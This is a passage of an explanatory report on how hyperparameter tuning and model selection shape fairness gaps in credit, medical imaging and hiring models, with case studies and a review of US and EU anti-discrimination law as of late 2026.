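Within a single year, the hyperparameters predicted the gap well for every learner. Counting the tests that started in 2015, the predictions failed in 8 of 20 cases after one year and in 12 of 20 after three or four years. They stayed accurate only for the two simplest learners, and only for the gap by sex.

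The results for race may partly reflect how little the gaps varied between configurations. In 2014, logistic regression's gaps by race varied by only about 14% of their average, compared with about 71% for sex. A small change from one year to the next could easily outweigh such slight differences. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the decision trees' gaps by sex also varied a lot between configurations, and prediction still failed after a year.

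Predictions of fairness gaps can fail even when the fairest configuration stays the same. Suppose three configurations have gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points in one year and 15, 20 and 25 in the next. Using the first year's gaps to predict the second's would give an R² of −5, but the order would not change, and a developer who had picked the first configuration would still have the fairest of the three. Robles Herrera and colleagues did not track individual configurations in this way. Their study is therefore good evidence that the size of a gap can change quickly, but weaker evidence that developers would have chosen the wrong configuration.

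### Small changes to a person's data

Robustness also matters for individual decisions. If a slight error in an applicant's data can reverse a decision, the outcome depends on luck, and this may affect some groups more than others.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. They measure how far each person is from the model's decision boundary, the line where its prediction changes, and calculate for each group

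*I*(τ) = people classified correctly and more than τ from the boundary ÷ all people in the group

where τ is the size of the change in the input. In their illustration, two models classify every example correctly. With the first, a change of size τ could reverse the predictions for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With the second, the figure is 30% for both. No accuracy score or comparison of error rates would separate the two models, so a developer could choose the second without giving up any accuracy or fairness by the usual measures.

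They tested five standard networks that predict a person's age group from a face photograph, a task they consider ethically flawed. In all five, a small change to the photograph tended to cause misclassification more easily for faces labelled "black" and less easily for faces labelled "asian". Because this pattern held across the networks, they attribute it partly to the data. For other groups, such as people over 60, the result depended on the network, so the choice of model also matters.

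Pretraining also contributed to differences between groups. After one pass through the face data, networks pretrained on ImageNet already showed these differences, while a network trained from scratch showed almost none because it had barely learned anything. Some of the early differences persisted to the end of training. A developer who starts from pretrained weights may therefore inherit a weakness that did not come from any setting in the later search.

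Distances to a neural network's decision boundary can only be estimated, because the boundary is too complicated to calculate exactly. Nanda and colleagues checked their two kinds of estimate against exact distances in a simple linear model. Estimates based on attacks, which look for a small change that reverses the prediction, matched the exact distances on which groups were less robust in 83% of cases, while estimates based on adding random noise matched in 67%. Small differences between groups may therefore come from the measurement method.

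Lenders can run a simpler check by counting the approved applicants in each group who score close to the cut-off. Suppose an error in reported income can move an applicant's score by two points. If 5% of approved applicants from the majority are within two points of the cut-off, compared with 15% from a minority, such an error could wrongly refuse three times the share of approved minority applicants, even if both groups have the same approval rate. Developers can run this check on every near-equal model without collecting new data.

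### A procedure for choosing

After a search, developers can compare all the near-equal models. The differences can be very large, as Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found for logistic regression on census data.

**1. Keep every configuration within the noise of the best.** All the configurations face the same validation applicants, so only the people on whom two of them differ can separate them. If *b* is the share that only the leader gets right and *c* the share that only its rival gets right, then

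standard error of the lead = √[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) ÷ *n*]

Suppose that, among 2,000 applicants, the leader is right and the rival wrong on 68, while the rival is right and the leader wrong on 52. The lead is 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.55. The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.9 points, so the rival may be the better model and stays on the shortlist. A slightly wider margin is sensible because the leader probably ranks first partly by luck, through the same selection effect that causes overtuning.

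**2. Developers should compare the group gaps over several training runs.** They should retrain each shortlisted configuration with different random seeds and look at the range of gaps as well as the average. They need group labels for the validation data. They also need to decide beforehand which error rate matters, because otherwise they could choose a measure that makes their preferred model look fair.

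**3. Test the shortlist on later data and at other sites.** A lender that develops its model on applicants from 2022 to 2024 can set aside those from 2025 for testing, though it must wait to see who defaults, which may take a year or more. To imitate a new site, developers can train on all regions but one, test on the region they left out, and repeat for each region. A single outside test can expose a fragile model, as it did with the tissue slides, but a model that does well at one new site may still fail at the next. Developers can also deliberately alter the data, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the times of blood tests.

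An invented shortlist shows how the results might fit together. The gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates, in percentage points.

| Configuration | Validation accuracy | Gap over five runs | Accuracy a year later | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.9% | 11 to 15 | 84% | 18 |
| B | 89.4% | 6 to 8 | 87% | 8 |
| C | 89.1% | 1 to 13 | 87% | 10 |

An ordinary search would return A. A developer who trained each configuration once might choose C after a lucky run with a gap of one point. B is the best choice on this evidence. The difference between its accuracy and A's on the validation data is within the noise, and B is more accurate a year later. Its gap is also smaller than A's and varies less between runs than C's.

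**4. Choosing a model and recording the reason**

Forde and colleagues discuss a 2019 survey in which Srivastava and colleagues asked people to pick the fairest of three imaginary skin-cancer models.

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 86% | 86% | 86% |

Most people picked the first model, which had the highest overall accuracy and the largest gap. Forde and colleagues point out that the second might be better if the disease were breast cancer, because far more women than men get it and the second model is slightly more accurate for women. Even that depends on whether its extra correct answers are cancers found or false alarms avoided, and accuracy counts both the same way.

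Since reasonable people can disagree about such a choice, the record should list the shortlisted models, their scores and gaps, the number of runs, who decided and why. Forde and colleagues argue that exposing these decisions makes it possible to hold people accountable. The record may also matter legally if a regulator asks whether the bank had a less discriminatory model available.

Developers who use the later data to choose a model need fresh data to estimate the error rates they publish. They should also repeat the comparison whenever they retrain, because in the census study the relationship between settings and gaps often stopped holding within a year.

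## Judging the harm to protected groups: evidence and legal tests

If a deployed model rejects qualified people from one group far more often than those from another, it harms that group whatever the cause. Showing that tuning caused the harm takes more evidence, because the data, the inputs, the learning algorithm or the decision cut-off can all produce the same gap. A bank that records how it chose its model can later show a court or regulator which models it compared.

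### What it takes to blame tuning

The effect of tuning on a group gap is the difference between two models trained on the same data and tested on the same new people:

gap added by tuning = gap of the tuned model − gap of the model before tuning

A discrimination lawyer may care more about another difference:

avoidable gap = gap of the tuned model − smallest gap of any near-equal model

Suppose a lender's model has a gap of 6 points under the software's default settings and 9 points after tuning, while another model that performs almost as well has a gap of 4. Tuning added 3 points, and the lender could have avoided 5 by using the other model. If the default gap had been 12 points, tuning would have removed 3, but the lender could still have avoided 5. It could then truthfully claim that tuning had made its model fairer, even though the gap was more than twice that of the other model.

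What a study can show about tuning depends on how its models differ.

| What differs between the models | What can explain a difference in their gaps |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is only one model | No comparison is possible |
| Random seed | Chance in training |
| Type of learner | The learner, together with the settings it happens to use |
| Hyperparameters | The settings |
| Score that the search optimises | The aim of the search |

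Only studies that compare hyperparameters, or the scores used to choose them, test tuning directly. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues compared default hyperparameters with the most accurate ones. Gaps between groups widened for tree-based learners on census data but narrowed on credit data. The bank-account fraud study by Cruz and colleagues is good evidence that gaps can be avoided, because its searches differed only in how they scored and chose configurations. Forde and colleagues trained chest X-ray networks that differed only in their random seeds, so the gaps they found show the effect of chance.

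Much of the evidence that people cite about harm falls short of this standard, including the best-known study of machine learning in mortgage lending.

### Flexible models in the mortgage market

*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines who gains when US mortgage lenders replace logistic regression with machine learning. The researchers used loans made between 2009 and 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. Their main comparison was between a logistic regression and a random forest, neither of which used the borrower's race as an input.

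The forest predicted default more accurately. A more accurate model lowers the predicted risk for some borrowers and raises it for others, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to have theirs lowered.

There are two possible reasons. The forest may have found real patterns of risk that are more common in some groups, which the researchers call flexibility. Or it may have inferred race from the other variables, which they call triangulation.

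Suppose logistic regression predicts the same 3.4% risk of default for every borrower in a certain set, while a random forest separates those with steady incomes from those with variable ones. Suppose also that 70% of group A and 45% of group B have steady incomes, and that A makes up 80% of the borrowers.

- **Flexibility.** In both groups, 2% of people with steady incomes default and 6% of people with variable incomes do. The forest predicts exactly those rates, so 70% of A and 45% of B get a lower predicted risk than before.
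- **Triangulation.** Income type makes no difference within either group, but 3.2% of A and 4.2% of B default for some reason that the data don't record. The forest predicts 3.3% for steady incomes and 3.5% for variable ones, only because income type gives a hint about group membership.

Giving the model each borrower's group separates the two cases. Income type would then add nothing to the prediction under triangulation, but would matter as much as before under flexibility.

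Fuster and colleagues applied the same logic to the real loans by training both kinds of model with and without race. They divided the total change, from a logistic regression without race to a forest with race, into a part due to race and a part due to the more flexible learner. Most of the change came from the added flexibility. The size of each part depends on which change is made first, but they write in a VoxEU column that the order did not affect their qualitative results.

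In these data, removing every proxy for race would have left most of the unequal effect in place. This matters for the Wells Fargo argument, which is that flexible models will find such proxies. A group can lose from a more accurate model simply because the old model was too crude to charge the group's riskier members more.

The researchers then used the predicted risks in a simple model of a credit market to see which loans lenders would make and at what rates. Machine learning increased the differences in interest rates between and within groups, but it benefited disadvantaged groups when lenders decided whether to grant a loan. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial data, summarises Fuster and colleagues' result as a likely rise in approvals for every group and higher average prices for African-American and Hispanic borrowers.

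Whether this is harmful depends on the borrower. Someone the old model would have rejected may be glad to get an expensive loan, while someone who would have qualified for a cheap loan now pays more. The gap in approval rates between groups would show only the improvement in access.

The study provides little evidence about tuning, because it compares types of model rather than tuned settings. A forest with larger leaves might have spread the predicted risks less widely, and the study could have tested that on the same loans. The interest rates are also simulated. Like most credit data, the records cover only people who got a loan, so they are least informative about the applicants whom machine learning would newly approve.

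### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

Medicine offers clearer cases of harm, because a missed illness is a mistake that nobody wants. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, trained networks on three large US collections of chest X-rays and measured

underdiagnosis rate = ill patients whom the model labels healthy ÷ all ill patients

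The rate was generally higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was even higher for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first, these patients would have to wait more often.

The researchers did not compare the networks with others tuned differently, so the result can't show that tuning was responsible. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that the gap could also come from wrong labels, differences in how common disease is, and the use of one cut-off for everybody.

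If a network gives everyone in one group slightly lower scores, a shared cut-off will miss more ill patients in that group and raise fewer false alarms there. A hospital could fix that gap by adjusting the cut-off, without retraining the network, but this would not correct faulty labels. Software produced the labels in these collections from radiologists' reports, so if the radiologists overlooked disease more often in one group, the measured gap could be too small or too large.

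Later work at other hospitals comes closer to testing model selection. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many networks on the same X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other sources. Methods that reduced gaps between groups on data from the original source often lost that improvement on data from a new one.

They also found that networks whose internal features contained less information about a patient's race, sex or age tended to have smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals. Selecting networks on that basis worked better there than selecting the one with the smallest gap on the original data. So choosing a model by its measured fairness can fail when conditions change, just as choosing it by accuracy can.

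### COMPAS and Amazon's recruiting tool

Zhou and colleagues cite two famous cases in the overview that makes the claim about tuning. Neither supports that claim.

The first is COMPAS, the commercial score for the risk of reoffending. In 2016 Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the score had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. (Zhou and colleagues report this second result the wrong way round.)

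These differences are large, and the errors can affect a person's freedom. But ProPublica had only the scores from one finished product. Its maker has not released the calculation or the development data, so outsiders cannot retrain it under other settings to see whether the gap changes. Different rates of recorded reoffending are also a simpler explanation for the gap. When these rates differ between groups, a score whose ratings mean the same thing for each group will normally produce unequal false positive rates, however its developers tuned it. And Wang and Russakovsky found that COMPAS hardly amplified the difference in its labels.

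Amazon's hiring tool is even less informative about tuning. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained models to rate job applicants, using ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms but could not be sure that they would not use other terms in the same way, and it eventually disbanded the team.

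The published account of the Amazon case includes no error rates by sex and no comparison of configurations. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to historical data dominated by men. Tuning for accuracy on the same résumés would probably have favoured a model that learned to prefer men, but the case doesn't test that.

### What the law asks about a model

US discrimination law uses two main tests, and neither requires proof that tuning caused a gap.

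**Disparate treatment** means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A lender does this if it uses race as an input or deliberately uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

**Disparate impact** occurs when a policy that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. For decades, the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), treated such practices as potentially unlawful. The lender had a defence if the practice served a genuine business purpose and no reasonable alternative would have served it equally well with less disparity between groups.

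Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting check in three steps: determine whether a protected group is worse off, look for a business justification, then search for an alternative with less impact. A hypothetical lender with two models illustrates the process.

| | Majority approved | Minority approved | Ratio of approval rates | Default rate among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | 60% | 42% | 70% | 3.0% |
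| Near-equal model | 59% | 50% | 85% | 3.0% |

A ratio of 70% suggests an adverse effect, since US employment agencies treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign and lenders often use the same rule of thumb. The lender can justify the model because it predicts default, which is a legitimate purpose. But the other model predicts default equally well and approves eight more minority applicants in every hundred, so it is a less discriminatory alternative.

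Near-equal models therefore matter a great deal to the legal test. If only one model were accurate, the lender's justification would normally end the matter. But a hyperparameter search produces hundreds of candidates, and some may meet the business need just as well with a smaller gap between groups. The legal question is then how much of the gap the lender could have avoided, regardless of whether tuning created it or left it in place.

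But an alternative model also has to be fair on new data. The D-hacking experiments by Black and colleagues show that a model can look fair on one split of the data by luck, so a lender that switched to it might gain nothing.

A claim can also depend on who must find a less discriminatory alternative. Under the test that the US housing department adopted in 2013, the person bringing the claim had to prove that one existed. But a rejected applicant has neither the lender's data nor its code. Unless the lender has a duty to search, or the applicant can get its records in a lawsuit, nobody may be able to prove that a less discriminatory model with nearly equal accuracy exists.

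### US lending rules in December 2026

The federal government has dropped disparate impact from most of its lending rules. In April 2025, President Trump made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under ECOA, followed with a proposed rule in November 2025. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule unchanged.

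CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deletes the old commentary and states that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A neutral criterion now violates the rule only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026.

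This change matters greatly for tuning because a search for accuracy that widens a gap by accident involves no such intention. Regulation B therefore no longer covers the situation in the Wells Fargo argument. If a lender measures the gap and keeps its model despite having a similarly accurate one with a smaller gap, a court would have to decide whether that amounts to intent.

ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the legal question is whether that wording covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does cover it, partly because that law forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to an action's effects. The CFPB finds no such phrase in ECOA and objects that earlier regulators relied entirely on committee reports from the 1970s. Opponents reply that Congress knew courts had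 already read similar words in employment law to include effects, and that a Senate report on the 1976 amendments expressly allowed courts to consider effects.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding. The new rule does not settle the matter, because courts have the final word on what a statute means.

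Two lawsuits ask courts to set aside the revised ECOA rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first in Washington in May. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, have a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), their services include helping lenders detect and reduce bias in machine-learning credit models.

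The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects an appeal whoever wins and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Boston on October 29.

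Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, and the 2015 decision still stands. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its regulations on disparate impact (HUD, 2026). In *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, Lehman (2026) explains that courts would then decide when such claims succeed, without a test written by the agency. HUD cannot abolish the liability by regulation because it comes from the Act.

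Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of US mortgages, repealed its fair-lending rule, according to Cooley's *FHFA Repeals Fair Housing and Fair Lending Rule*. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

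### State law and the Earnest case

States can still enforce their own discrimination and consumer laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment remain enforceable and that they will continue to enforce them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A lender's obligations therefore depend on where its customers live.

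In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general alleged that the company had failed to reduce the risk that its underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

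The alleged failures occurred at several points in development:

- **Inputs.** One variable was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that it put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.
- **Rules around the model.** The ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process in which "knockout rules" rejected some applicants early. No tuning of the later stages could help them.
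- **Testing.** The National Law Review reports an allegation that the company had not assessed its models for discriminatory effects.

Earnest settled, so no court tested these claims. The settlement requires the company to maintain a detailed oversight system for its models, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The case is strong evidence that regulators will examine how a lender builds its models, but the allegations concern inputs, rules and missing tests, not Earnest's choice of configuration.

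Federal examiners came closer to answering that question shortly before the policy changed. *Supervisory Highlights: Advanced Technologies Special Edition* (January 2025) describes the CFPB's reviews of credit-card lenders whose scoring models produced worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. Using open-source software, CFPB examiners found alternative models that seemed to meet the lenders' business needs with smaller disparities, and told the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves. The inspections were confidential and the CFPB published no error rates, so outsiders can't check how large the avoidable gaps were or whether they persisted on new data.

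The Massachusetts settlement also relied partly on ECOA. A state bringing a similar case today would have good reason to rely on its own law.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the development process more directly. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and document how they built the system. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, which removes one common obstacle to measuring gaps between groups.

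The Act doesn't expressly require a developer to compare near-equal models and choose the least discriminatory one. Separate EU equality laws come closer to requiring this, because they prohibit indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to services unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A lender would find it hard to show that a model was necessary if another did the same job with a smaller gap between groups.

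The high-risk category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. These duties might therefore not apply to a model like the one in the bank-account study, even though it refused honest older applicants more often than honest younger ones.

Under the Act as adopted, the duties for credit scoring apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so lenders need to check which date applies to their system.

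### Should lenders have to search?

Emily Black and colleagues argue in a law-review article, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), that companies should have to make a reasonable search for a fairer model before they deploy one. Their argument starts from the number of models that are nearly equal in accuracy. If a fairer one often exists with little or no loss of accuracy, they argue, a lender that never looks is choosing to keep an avoidable gap between groups. They add that only the lender has the data, the code and the trained configurations.

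Opponents of the CFPB rule add that intent is very hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision, because the bank's staff may not have wanted the outcome or even known about it.

In the conference draft *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Accuracy measures how well a model predicts a chosen outcome, and that outcome is only a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. For instance, an employer may want good workers but train a model to find people who resemble its current staff. A fairer model that is less accurate at predicting resemblance may be better at finding good workers.

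This argument is persuasive when the recorded outcomes are biased, as Wick and colleagues showed with altered labels, but less so when a lender predicts actual repayment. Cofone also argues that measures such as equal opportunity can't conflict with accuracy because they are defined by error rates. But suppose a lender approves 90 of 100 good borrowers in one group and 80 of 100 in the other. Refusing ten more good borrowers from the first group would achieve equal opportunity, but it would add ten mistakes and lower neither group's error rate.

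The CFPB makes the main case against liability for effects, and its arguments would also apply to a duty to search. It is concerned that lenders will consider race and sex when they design their policies, which ECOA was meant to stop, and that balancing results between racial groups may violate the Constitution. It also warns that the burden on AI developers could prevent lenders from using models that expand access to credit. The findings on mortgage approvals in *Predictably Unequal* give this last concern some support, since a lender that gave up flexible models to avoid a lawsuit might refuse more people from every group.

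Some lenders doubt that a duty is necessary. One industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. That incentive exists, but it can be very weak when developers choose a configuration. In the earlier example with 9,000 and 1,000 applicants, the search lowered accuracy for the smaller group by eight points to avoid ten mistakes overall. A lender also never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

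A stronger practical objection is that developers can always train one more configuration, so the search has no end. Credit unions complained to the CFPB that examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently, and a vague duty to search would make that worse. The duty could cover only the near-equal configurations that the lender has already trained. Comparing their approval rates by group requires almost no extra computation, although the lender would need fresh data to confirm the result.

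It would also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. US lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, so they estimate it from names and addresses. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may continue to test their decisions this way. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The new wording also covers intentional proxies that give a group an advantage, so cautious lenders may be reluctant to choose a model on the grounds that it approves more applicants from one group.

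Limiting the search would not resolve the constitutional objection, because someone would still use the results for each group to choose the model. Defenders can reply that the chosen model applies the same rule to every applicant and need not use race as an input. The lawsuits over Regulation B may not settle that dispute, since they mainly concern whether ECOA covers disparate impact.
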